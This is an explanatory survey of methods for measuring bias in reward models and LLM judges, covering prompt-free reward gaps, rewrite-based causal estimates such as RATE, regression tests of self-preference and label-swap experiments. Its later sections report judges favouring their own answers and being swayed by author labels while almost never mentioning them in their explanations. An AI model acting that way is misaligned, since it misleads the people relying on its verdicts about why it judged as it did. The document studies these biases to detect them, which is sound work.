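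Averaging each response's score over many prompts and subtracting one average from the other can give a misleading prompt-free gap. Mao and colleagues give an example in which, for one prompt in a thousand, response A scores a million and B scores 0. For all the others, A scores 0 and B scores 1. The averages are 1,000 for A and 0.999 for B, although the model prefers B for 99.9% of prompts.

They therefore average preferences instead of scores. Write Δ(x) for the reward gap between A and B under prompt x, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) for the logistic function, which turns a gap into the probability that people prefer A. The prompt-free gap is the number d for which:

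average of σ(Δ(x) − d) over plausible prompts x = 1/2

Subtracting d leaves the model with no preference between A and B on average. The prompt-related gap for a particular prompt x is Δ(x) − d. In the example with the million-point score, d is about −1, which correctly favours B. One extreme score can't dominate the average because a single probability can't exceed 1.

Mao and colleagues arrive at this rule through information theory. They require that the preference left after subtracting d carry no information about the prompt-free preference, and that it vary as much as possible over the dataset. The second condition rules out the useless solution of subtracting an enormous number, which meets the first condition by making the remaining preference the same for every prompt. The one-half rule satisfies both conditions, but their proof does not exclude other solutions that do equally well,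 so the best argument for the rule is its simple interpretation.

### An example with three prompts

Suppose A is a long explanation of how vaccines work and B is a short one. One prompt asks for a thorough explanation, another just asks how vaccines work, and a third asks for a brief answer. The three prompts are equally likely, and A's reward minus B's is 3, 1 and −1, respectively.

The average preference falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search can find the right value. If the model's scores lie between −4 and 4, d must lie between −8 and 8. The search tries the middle of the range, keeps the half that contains the answer and repeats:

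| Range for d | Value tried | σ of the three remaining gaps | Average | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 to 8 | 0 | 0.953, 0.731, 0.269 | 0.651 | Try a larger d |
| 0 to 8 | 4 | 0.269, 0.047, 0.007 | 0.108 | Try a smaller d |
| 0 to 4 | 2 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.047 | 0.349 | Try a smaller d |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0.881, 0.500, 0.119 | 0.500 | Stop |

The prompt-free gap is 1. The gap of 3 for the thorough request is therefore 1 prompt-free plus 2 prompt-related. For the neutral request, the whole gap of 1 is prompt-free. For the brief request, the prompt-related part is −2, which outweighs the general preference for A and makes the total gap −1.

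Here d equals the ordinary average of the gaps because they are evenly spaced around 1. If the first gap were 9 instead of 3, the ordinary average would rise to 3 but d would rise only to about 1.35.

### Which prompts count as plausible

The answer also depends on how much weight each prompt gets. In principle, a prompt's weight is the probability that these two responses were written for it. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the prompt's frequency times the probability of each response given that prompt. A developer who has the language model that wrote the responses can compute the response probabilities. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the real prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among other prompts drawn from the data.

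The choice of p can change the result a lot. Suppose the real prompt was the request for a thorough explanation. If that prompt has a weight of one third, the prompt-free gap is 1, as above. With a weight of 0.8 it is about 2.6, and with a weight of 1 it is 3, so the whole gap counts as prompt-free even though the reward model hasn't changed. Mao and colleagues call this extreme a pessimistic estimate, because without other prompts for comparison there is no evidence that the preference depends on the prompt. The exact probabilities would often give a result close to this extreme, since a long response is usually far more likely under its own prompt than under any other. Two prompt-free gaps are comparable only if the testers weighted the prompts the same way.

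The method also needs a separate score for each response. Mao and colleagues don't apply it to language models that compare two responses in a single input, because the order of the responses can affect the result.

### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues use the decomposition to decide which preference pairs a reward model should learn from at each step. They measure how much higher the preferred response's prompt-free score is than the rejected one's. If this gap is large, the model already favours the preferred response whatever the prompt, and more training on that pair could strengthen a general bias. If the gap is small or negative, training on the pair can correct a bias or teach the model to use the prompt. The method trains on pairs whose gap is below a moving threshold and puts the others back to be tried again later, up to a limited number of times.

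The first test of the new method used a Llama model with one billion parameters and two artificial datasets made from SHP, a collection of preferences between Reddit replies. In one dataset, the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs, the same proportion as in the word-counter example. With ordinary training, the prompt-free gaps soon favoured the longer response, even in pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. With the new method, the prompt-free gaps stayed closer to zero while the prompt-related gaps grew.

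Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%, but accuracy on its difficult chat questions rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%. Guessing between two responses would get 50%, so the new model still usually scored the wrong response higher on these questions.

For the other dataset, the researchers took half of the SHP pairs and added a copy of each with the preference reversed and an extra instruction in the prompt. If people had preferred the longer response, the new instruction asked for one "as short as possible", and otherwise it asked for one as long as possible. A scorer that ignores the prompt can't get both the original and the copy right. Ordinary training on this dataset reached 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone. The new method reached 51.6% with the reversed copies included, so it avoided nearly all of the drop.

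Mao and colleagues then trained larger reward models on ordinary preference data. They compared their method with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds deliberately mismatched prompts and responses to the training data. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy over three runs.

| Starting model and training data | Standard training | RRM | Selection by prompt-free gap |
|---|---|---|---|
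| Llama 3 8B, 300,000 pairs from a mixed dataset | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B, the same pairs | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B, SHP | 63% | 67% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, SHP | 55% | 58% | 64% |

They also used the Llama reward models trained on SHP to pick the best of 32 answers from a chat model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference system, the new method raised the win rate from 45.1% to 48.3%, and from 35.8% to 44.7% after a statistical correction for length. The larger gain after the correction suggests that the new reward model relied less on length.

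These improvements are substantial, but they don't show that the larger models learned to use the prompt more. Losing a general preference for length could raise accuracy by itself. Pairs with small prompt-free gaps are also likely to be difficult for the model, and extra practice on difficult pairs might help on its own. A comparison with a method that selects pairs by their total reward gap could separate these explanations, but the researchers compared their method only with standard training and RRM.

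They also acknowledge that adding two parts together may not describe how a reward model works. If a model multiplied a response's suitability by its length, the advantage of a longer response would vary with the prompt, and no single number could capture it. In a simulation of such a model, most pairs in which people preferred the shorter response still had smaller prompt-free gaps. The method could therefore still pick out useful training pairs, but the researchers don't think the prompt-related part is accurate enough to use as a score.

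### Gaps that survive a random prompt

A test of an existing reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, motivated the decomposition. Mao and colleagues took response pairs from two datasets in the model's training data, replaced the prompts with random ones from the same data and recalculated the difference in reward within each pair. The differences stayed centred on their original values. They conclude that this model's preferences depend mainly on the responses, and warn that it could rank responses wrongly when a prompt calls for a different order. The test covered only one model, and because that model had trained on these pairs, it may have partly memorised which responses were preferred.

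A more basic objection is that a random prompt seldom gives a reason to rank two responses differently. Suppose that response A correctly explains why the sky is blue and response B claims that the sky reflects the sea. Neither helps someone who wants to descale a kettle. One person, if forced to choose, might still pick A because it is true, while another might call it a tie. Either an unchanged gap between their scores or a gap of zero is therefore defensible.

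The test is informative when the new prompt changes which response is better. If the user asks for a common myth about why the sky is blue, B should score higher. A scorer that still rates A higher by the same margin has not taken the request into account.

A large prompt-free gap isn't necessarily a bias either. True statements and clear writing improve answers to most questions, so a good reward model should usually score them higher regardless of the exact question. But a preference for length can produce a gap of the same size. The decomposition measures how much of a preference depends on the prompt, and testers still have to find out which features of the responses cause the rest.

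### Why gaps can persist when both scores fall

The result for QRM-Llama3-8B seems to conflict with the large falls in score that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found under random prompts. Both can be right if a wrong prompt lowers the two scores by about the same amount. The two explanations of the blue sky might score as follows:

| Prompt | Correct explanation | Explanation with the myth | Gap |
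|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| How do I descale a kettle? | −1.4 | −2.8 | 1.4 |

Each response loses 3.5 points for being off topic, which is a large effect in a test of score levels, but a test of reward gaps misses it because the two penalties cancel. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski make the same general point about gap tests. They did not test QRM-Llama3-8B, so it isn't certain that this happened in that model.

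This penalty differs from the offset c(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt. Instructions for descaling a kettle would receive no penalty under the kettle prompt. The penalty cancels in the table only because both responses are off topic.

Offsets don't cancel in a test of score levels, which is why such a test needs a control like the fixed reply. A tester can remove both the offsets and the general preferences by scoring two responses under two prompts. Let A be the correct explanation of the sky and K the instructions for descaling a kettle, and calculate:

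[r(sky, A) − r(sky, K)] − [r(kettle, A) − r(kettle, K)]

Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels inside each pair of brackets, and anything that depends only on the response cancels when one pair is subtracted from the other. If K scores −1.6 under the sky prompt and 2.0 under the kettle prompt, the result is 3.7 − (−3.4) = 7.1, which comes entirely from how well the responses and prompts match. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a similar model to scores under real and substituted prompts. The match between a response and its own prompt had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response alone.

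A scorer could still get a high result just by recognising the topic. A harder version of the test uses two responses on the same topic, such as the correct explanation and a common misconception, with one prompt requesting each.

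## Changing one feature and measuring the effect on the score

To find out whether a reward model scores an answer higher because it is longer, more accurate or more polite, a tester can change one of these features and score the answer again. But an edit meant to change one feature usually changes others too.

### A difference in averages and a causal effect

Testers often start with a collection of texts, some with the feature of interest and some without. The easiest calculation compares the average scores of the two groups. With W = 1 for texts that have the feature, W = 0 for texts that lack it, and r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x:

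difference in averages = average of r(x, y) where W = 1 − average of r(x, y) where W = 0

The causal effect compares each response with another version of itself. Let y(1) be the version with the feature and y(0) the version without it, the two being otherwise identical:

average effect = average of [r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))] over all the texts

Only one version of each text exists, so someone has to write the other. The two calculations agree if the groups are alike in everything else that affects the score. In general:

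difference in averages = effect on the texts that have the feature + [what those texts would score without it − what the other texts score]

For the word counter described earlier, the effect of quality is zero, and the bracket accounts for the whole difference of 60 points.

### Texts that have the feature and texts that lack it

A tester can also average the effect over each group separately:

effect on texts that have the feature = average of [r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))] where W = 1

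effect on texts that lack it = average of [r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))] where W = 0

Statisticians call these the effects on the treated and on the untreated. The overall effect is their average, weighted by the size of each group.

Suppose 30% of the answers in a collection are formal, mostly replies to legal questions, and 70% are casual chat. Making a legal reply casual lowers its score by 0.7 points, so formality has an effect of +0.7 on those texts. Making a chat reply formal lowers its score by 0.3 points, so the effect there is −0.3. The overall effect is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−0.3) = 0. A tester who reported only this figure would conclude that the scorer ignores tone, although tone affects the score of every text.

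*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a similar example about conciseness. A summary should be more concise than creative writing, so shortening the text can improve a summary but spoil a story. A good evaluator should therefore respond differently to the same edit under different prompts, and averaging the effect over both kinds of task would hide that difference.

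Which figure to report depends on the question. A teacher needs the effect on essays without a formal tone to know whether students could gain marks by adopting one, and the effect on formal essays to know how much the tone already adds to their marks.

### Why RATE rewrites each text twice

Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the missing versions. They told it to change only one feature of an answer, such as its length. But GPT-4o also tends to correct spelling and tidy formatting, whichever feature it is told to change. If a reward model gives tidy text higher scores, the difference in score between the original and a longer rewrite includes the effect of tidying as well as the effect of length.

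Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), compares two rewrites instead:

1. Label each text according to whether it has the feature.
2. Have a language model reverse the feature, for example by making a short text longer.
3. Have it rewrite the result to restore the original feature, here by making the text shorter again.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
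5. Average these differences over all the texts, or over each group.

Suppose a short answer scores 0.14, a longer rewrite scores 0.12, and a second rewrite, shortened again, scores 0.16. Comparing the original with the first rewrite puts the effect of length at 0.12 − 0.14 = −0.02. RATE compares the two rewrites instead and gives 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04. The original and the second rewrite are both short, so the 0.02 difference between their scores comes from the tidying, which made the simple comparison show only half of the penalty for length.

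The published paper lists eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of explanations by Reddit users, with their scores from the ArmoRM reward model. The last two columns below give the effect of length on each answer's score, calculated from unrounded scores.

| Topic of the answer | Original | First rewrite | Rewritten back | Simple comparison | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting games (short) | 0.117 | 0.155 | 0.147 | +0.038 | +0.007 |
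| Solid-state drives (short) | 0.134 | 0.174 | 0.163 | +0.040 | +0.010 |
| Aluminium foil (short) | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.104 | +0.017 | −0.009 |
| Industrialisation (short) | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.121 | +0.022 | +0.007 |
| Baseball and cricket (long) | 0.140 | 0.133 | 0.125 | +0.008 | −0.007 |
| Gravity (long) | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.083 | +0.002 | +0.005 |
| The website Digg (long) | 0.137 | 0.113 | 0.110 | +0.024 | −0.003 |
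| Nuking a hurricane (long) | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.140 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

The four long originals score 0.014 more on average than the four short ones. The estimated effect of length is 0.019 by the simple comparison and 0.002 by RATE. Eight answers are too few to conclude much about ArmoRM, but they show why the two estimates differ. The sentences in the answer about shooting games didn't start with capital letters. GPT-4o added the capitals when it lengthened the answer and kept them when it shortened the text again.

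### Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true effect of length on a real reward model, so Reber and colleagues first tried RATE on artificial problems. In one, they scored IMDB film reviews and measured the effect of starting with a vowel, which should be about zero. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel.

One such review, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o removed the opening "It", so the review started with "Great", but it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Putting "It" back left the score at −5.6. The simple comparison gives a two-point penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE gives none. Over the whole dataset, the penalty estimated by the simple comparison and by the difference in averages grew as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

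In another test, the researchers used a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative and treated its output as a reward. Length should have little effect on this reward. They selected reviews so that between 50% and 100% of the positive ones were long, with the opposite pattern among the negative ones. The difference in averages changed greatly with the selection. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed close to zero, though the simple comparison drifted downwards as the correlation between length and positivity grew.

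The true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores is unknown, but it should not depend on which texts a tester selects. When the researchers selected texts so that the helpful ones were increasingly likely to be complex, the difference in averages rose. RATE's estimate changed much less, and it was somewhat steadier than the simple comparison. This test is weaker than the other two because a method could give a steady but wrong estimate.

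### Length bias in published reward models

On several leading reward models, comparing averages gave much larger estimates of the effect than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias others have reported may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages.

The company NCSOFT made one of these models by trying to remove several biases, including one towards length, from a model called FsfairX. The difference in averages suggests that this worked. According to RATE, length bias improved by less, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. If FsfairX responded less to length itself than people thought, there was less bias to remove, and training against length may have lowered the scores for other things that long answers tend to contain.

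This does not overturn Singhal and colleagues' evidence that training against a learned reward made responses longer. RATE measures what happens to the score when GPT-4o lengthens a text while trying to keep everything else the same. A language model in training can lengthen its responses in any way that raises the score, including by adding lists and examples. Reber and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how a reward model's causal sensitivity to a feature affects the behaviour of a model trained on it.

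The method is cheap enough for routine use. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### When the side effects don't cancel

The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average rests on two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum of two parts: a, which depends on the feature and on everything the rewriter never touches, and b, which depends on whatever the rewriter may alter along the way. For a text that has the feature, the comparisons are then:

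simple comparison = [a(with) + b(original)] − [a(without) + b(rewritten)]

RATE = [a(with) + b(rewritten again)] − [a(without) + b(rewritten)]

The other assumption is that the rewriter's side effects follow the same pattern whether it adds the feature or removes it. Then b(rewritten again) equals b(rewritten) on average, so the two cancel and RATE leaves a(with) − a(without), the causal effect. The rewriter can make different changes each time, as long as no change is more likely in one direction than in the other.

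RATE's calculation fails if a reward model penalizes typos more in some texts than in others. Suppose a formal text scores 6 without typos and 4 with them, while a casual text scores 5 without typos and 4.5 with them. Among texts with typos, formality lowers the score by half a point. But RATE compares two versions without typos, so it estimates that formality raises the score by one point, which is correct for typo-free texts but not for the texts in the dataset.

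Side effects that occur in only one direction are a bigger problem. In one of the paper's samples, an answer lists what a degree in criminal justice can do for a graduate. When GPT-4o was told to make the answer negative, it changed "able to" to "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Rewriting it to be positive again brought the score back to 0.109. Under RATE, the whole fall counts as an effect of sentiment, though the negative version also gives the user a different and probably false answer.

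Comparing each original with its second rewrite can miss such errors. Reber and colleagues use this comparison to show that rewriting has side effects, since a perfect rewriter would return the scores to where they started. But the criminal-justice answer nearly passes, because the second rewrite undid the damage of the first. A better check is to repeat the typo experiment by building a correlation between the feature and some other property into the test data and seeing whether the estimate moves. This check covers only the properties that the tester thinks of.

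By contrast, RATE can correct for even a large side effect if it persists in the second rewrite. In another sample, the original asks the user what "task rabbit" means. When told to make this more positive, GPT-4o replaced the question with an explanation of what the company does. The score rose from 0.077 to 0.108, but the explanation stayed in the second rewrite, which scored 0.094. The estimated effect of sentiment is 0.031 by the simple comparison and 0.014 by RATE.

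When the feature is length, persistent additions can leave the shorter of RATE's two rewrites longer than the original, so that the texts being compared differ in length less than the tester intended. For example, the original answer about solid-state drives just listed smaller sizes as an advantage, but the version rewritten to be short again still explained that small drives suit compact devices. Reporting the word counts of both rewrites would show how large a change in length produced the effect.

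### Features that can't be changed alone

Helpfulness is harder to isolate. A rewriter can make an answer more helpful by adding a missing step, correcting a mistake or cutting a digression, but each of these also changes the answer's completeness, accuracy or length. An answer can't become more helpful and stay otherwise identical, so "the effect of helpfulness" has no single value. Reber and colleagues note that a different instruction produces different rewrites, and so changes the feature being tested. A tester who tells the rewriter to add relevant information is measuring the effect of one way of being helpful, and should report the result as such.

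Some texts don't have the feature. When the researchers had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about whether the user was folding them to be "annoyingly the same size". They inspected samples and dropped datasets where this happened often.

Other methods try to keep edits small. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find the words that bear on one of 15 attributes, such as clarity or harmlessness, and then to edit mainly around those words. The edits make the preferred response worse or the rejected one better, and the paper counts how often the reward model's choice flips. In one example, advice to revise for a chemistry exam with a friend still scores higher than the other response when it is made vaguer, but scores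 lower when it is changed to advice to copy from the friend.

Counting flips is easy to understand, but the count depends on the original reward gap as well as the size of the effect. An edit that lowers the preferred response's reward by 0.5 points flips a choice with a gap of 0.3 but not one with a gap of 1. Jiang and colleagues also do not correct for side effects, and their three reward models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

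*RewardExplainer* (2026) also gives the rewriter evidence about which parts of a response show the behaviour. GPT-5-mini rated the quality of the resulting edits at an average of 9.32 out of 10 when they removed a behaviour, compared with 7.97 for edits made with an ordinary instruction to rewrite. When the edits added a behaviour, the averages were much closer, at 9.60 and 9.38. *DynaCF* (2026) automatically discards an edit if it shares too few words with the original or, for some kinds of text, fails to preserve the original's numbers. Such checks would catch a changed date but not "unable" in place of "able".

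Comparing two rewrites is useful even without restoring the original. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote scientific papers to present their novelty more or less favourably. Among papers that had originally scored 3, a Gemini 3.5 model gave the favourable versions an average of 4.73, an apparent gain of 1.73. But the unfavourable versions also rose, to 3.73. The rewriting may have improved the papers' general polish, or papers selected for low scores may have scored low the first time partly by chance. Either way, the one-point difference between the two versions is a better estimate of how much the presentation of novelty affects the score.

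### When nobody can make the edit

Some features can't be edited on their own. People suspect that language models favour their own answers, but a tester can't turn an answer that Claude wrote into one that GPT wrote without changing the text. (Attaching a false name to the answer only tests the judge's response to the name.) The tester can instead find answers that are equally good by some independent measure and check whether the judge scores its own higher.

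Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, did this with regression, which estimates the contribution of several factors to a score at once. Nine language models each answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and requests for summaries. Three trained people rated every answer on six qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the same nine models then judged all the answers. The regression for each judge has this form:

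judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ × (1 if the judge wrote the answer) + λ × (1 if a related model wrote it) + error

The constant allows for harsh and lenient judges and for differences between the six qualities. β shows how closely the judge follows the human ratings, and γ is the bonus it gives its own work. For example, if the constant is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, the judge gives 0.4 to another model's answer that people rated 0.5, and 0.65 to an answer of its own with the same rating.

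The human ratings are essential because a judge that writes better answers than its rivals should score them higher, while a biased judge that writes worse ones might give every model about the same score. With the ratings included, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from their own families. Llama 3 8B marked down its own answers. Some of these effects were only about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but the gaps between the top models were about the same size.

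### Length after controlling for quality

The researchers also added each answer's length to the regression, measured relative to the other answers to the same prompt. Longer answers tended to get higher scores from the judges, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human ratings.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues can conclude that, among answers that people rated equally, these judges did not noticeably prefer the longer ones. This fits RATE's finding that length itself matters less than the raw figures suggest, and it comes from a quite different method. But it would also happen if people and judges overrated long answers to the same degree. Suppose that Q is an answer's true quality and L its length, that the judge's score is Q + bL and that the human rating is Q + hL. Then:

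judge's score = human rating + (b − h) × L

The regression estimates b − h, the judge's preference for length minus the people's. If b and h are both 0.3, the estimated bias is zero. If people dislike long answers, so that h is −0.2, an unbiased judge (b = 0) appears to favour length by 0.2.

Random errors in the human ratings cause a different problem. Suppose that longer answers really are better, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality, and that a judge scores quality perfectly. If chance accounts for half of the variation in the human ratings, controlling for them lowers the apparent effect of length from 0.5 to 0.29 instead of to zero, because the ratings capture only part of the quality and length predicts some of the rest.

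The raters in this study agreed unanimously 81% of the time, but most of the scores were high, and agreement corrected for chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. If longer answers were generally better, errors in the ratings should have left some apparent effect of length, so those errors are unlikely to explain why the effect disappeared. The main alternative explanation is still a preference that people and judges share. The narrow range of scores may also have left little room for an effect to show.

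To check the human ratings, the researchers replaced them with scores from other families of language models and found similar results for self-preference. This helps rule out errors that only people make, but not a bias that people and language models share. A better reference for testing the effect of length would be a measure that length cannot bias, such as the share of an answer's factual claims that an expert has verified.

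Public leaderboards often adjust for length without measuring quality. Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark with an LLM judge, adds the relative length of the two answers to a Bradley-Terry model, according to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026). *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that a similar correction raised AlpacaEval's agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that such corrections help, but they can't distinguish padding from content, so a model whose answers are longer because they explain more may lose some of the credit it deserves.

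### What people would have preferred

Rewriting and rescoring show what a reward model responds to. To know whether it should respond that way, a developer may want to know what people respond to, and preference data don't always show this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask a chatbot specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like the jargon because they are experts. A developer could conclude from the data that jargon makes medical answers better, though other users might have preferred a plain explanation. Expertise is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the answers people see and the ones they choose.

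Preference data support causal conclusions if people who see different answers would otherwise have judged the same way, after adjusting for known differences such as expertise. Assigning prompts to people at random would achieve this, but developers often let people write their own. The data also need overlap, meaning every relevant combination of features has to occur. Regression has the same requirement, so it can't separate the effect of quality from that of length when the better answer is always the longer one.

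Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much poor overlap reduces a reward model's accuracy. They took responses with existing scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the better response by a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight. They then trained reward models on different sets of pairs, varying the correlation between the two qualities from set to set. The table shows how often each model picked the better response in new pairs.

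| Correlation in training | New pairs with the same correlation | New pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on pairs like the training data would see accuracy fall by less than two points. On pairs where the qualities conflict, accuracy falls by nearly seven points, and guessing would get 50%. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset, which developers use to train real reward models. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to a shortage of informative examples, so adding much more data could in principle repair it unless the correlation is perfect.

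Confounding was a bigger problem. In an Anthropic dataset, people who judged helpfulness mostly wrote ordinary requests, while people who judged harmlessness tried to provoke harmful replies. The researchers used a version with extra labels for how each group would have judged the other's conversations. When they trained models only on the original combinations of request and goal, accuracy on the swapped combinations was just under 55%, even though the models were given the goal to apply. Accuracy improved when the researchers added swapped examples to the training data, and also when they used a design that discouraged the model from using the type of request as a clue to the rater's goal.

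A rewriting test could show that the finished reward model rewards jargon in answers to laypeople, but to find out whether laypeople want the jargon, someone has to show them both versions.

### Changing the instruction instead of the text

A tester can also leave the text unchanged and change what an LLM judge pays attention to. In *PRISM* (unrelated to the dataset of that name), Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) tell a judge to give one attribute more weight than usual, then less, and record how the score changes.

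In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol rated a one-line summary of a football article 6 out of 10. The summary said that Barcelona had no plans to replace their coach. The score fell to 5 when the model was told to give more weight to how much important content the summary included, and rose to 7 when it was told to give this less weight. The model evidently detected that the summary left things out, since otherwise there would be no reason for the score to move in these directions.

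The method's main purpose is to correct scores. For each attribute, it records two changes:

change with more weight = score with more weight − ordinary score

change with less weight = ordinary score − score with less weight

In this example, both changes are −1. A regression on texts that people have already rated then gives a coefficient for each change. The corrected score is the ordinary score minus the sum of each change multiplied by its coefficient. If both coefficients were 0.25, the summary's score would rise from 6 to 6.5, as if the judge had given coverage somewhat less weight.

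The researchers tested this on 1,600 news summaries and 1,056 short stories. The table shows how closely the scores' ranking of summaries of the same article, or stories from the same prompt, matched the ranking by human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Jev is a model that outputs probabilities for five score levels instead of text.

| Judge and material | Ordinary score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
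| Jev, summaries | 0.654 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, summaries | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Jev, stories | 0.459 | 0.599 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, stories | 0.462 | 0.546 |

On four further benchmarks, tested only with Jev, the gains were at most 1.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance. The correction also moves the judge's judgments towards the human ratings, including any biases in them. *Play Favorites* similarly uses human ratings as the measure of quality in its regression.

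Telling a judge to give an attribute more or less weight has side effects, just as rewriting does. For six attributes, Yamamoto and Kuroki compared both instructions with one to give the attribute its usual weight. Part of the change in Jev's scores went in opposite directions for "more" and "less", as it should. Another part, about 0.9 times as large, was the same for both. A tester who tried only "more" could mistake this common shift for sensitivity to the attribute.

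The coefficients are even harder to interpret. Eight instructions about style, including length, were about as effective at correcting Jev's scores for summaries (0.710) as eight about qualities such as accuracy and coherence (0.705), and using all sixteen added almost nothing (0.711). A large coefficient for length therefore doesn't show that the judge gives length too much weight, and the researchers don't claim that their coefficients reveal its internal weights. A lower score under an instruction to emphasise accuracy also doesn't show that the judge found an error, because it may mark down any summary that reads carelessly. Putting a false statement into a well-written summary would test this.

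## Labels that should not matter, and whether the evaluator admits using them

Rewriting a text nearly always changes more than the tester intended. A tester can avoid this by changing only the information that comes with the text, such as the author's name or the date. If the verdict then changes by more than it would if the test were repeated unchanged, the text can't explain the difference.

### Swapping the labels

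Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked LLM judges to choose the better of two texts and briefly explain why. The prompt also labelled each text with a sentence, for example that a human or a language model had written it. The researchers then ran the same pair again with the labels swapped.

Both runs are necessary. GPT-4o compared 100 pairs of short stories, with a human label on the first story and a language-model label on the second, and chose the first story 78% of the time. That looks like a strong preference for human authors. But with the labels exchanged, it still chose the first story 62% of the time. Much of the 78% therefore came from the stories themselves or from their position. The effect of the label is the difference between the two runs:

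shift = share choosing the first text when it has label a and the second has label b − share choosing the first text when it has label b and the second has label a

Here the shift is 16 percentage points. Over both runs, the story with the human label won 58% of the time, where 50% would mean the label had no effect.

Subtracting removes a steady preference for the first position, but if a judge nearly always picks the same position, a label can change few of its verdicts. A full design therefore tests four versions of each pair, combining both orders of the texts with both assignments of the labels. *The Silent Judge* swapped only the labels.

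The paper defines its measure as the share of verdicts that flip, but calculates it as the difference above, in which flips in opposite directions cancel. One of its largest shifts is 30 points, from 72% to 42%. With 100 pairs, anywhere from 30 to 86 verdicts could have flipped to produce that shift.

### Which labels changed the verdict

That 30-point shift occurred on answers from ELI5, a dataset of explanations by Reddit users, where GPT-4o favoured whichever answer was dated 2025 over the one dated 1950. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same, with a shift of 16 points. On the stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini.

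Marioriyad and colleagues also found that the judges preferred a human author to a language model and a language model to an unknown source. An expert label had a larger effect, though they tested it only with GPT-4o on ELI5. It moved the verdict by 18 points against an unknown source, compared with 7 for an ordinary human label.

Gemini's verdicts on stories don't fit a simple ranking of sources. The human label beat the language-model label by 22 points, and the language-model label beat the unknown source by 5, but the human label beat the unknown source by only 6. Either a label's effect depends on the label next to it, or chance accounts for part of the 22 points.

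*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the shifts on LitBench in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
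| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

The judges also favoured older authors, by 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 8 for GPT-4o on the stories. Gender changed the verdict by at most about 6 points, in no consistent direction, and the shifts for ethnicity were also small and mixed. This may be because developers train their models not to discriminate by gender or ethnicity but don't think of labels like "uneducated" or "1950", though the study did not test this.

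With only 100 pairs, small shifts may be due to chance. If ten verdicts flip and each is equally likely to go either way, chance can easily produce a net shift of six points. Chance could therefore explain GPT-4o's 4-point preference for a language model over an unknown source, but not the 74-point shift for education.

### Newer judges

All of these judges are old by now, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found label effects in ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To test whether judges favour their own work, the study had each model choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, so that differences in the models' writing styles could not affect the results.

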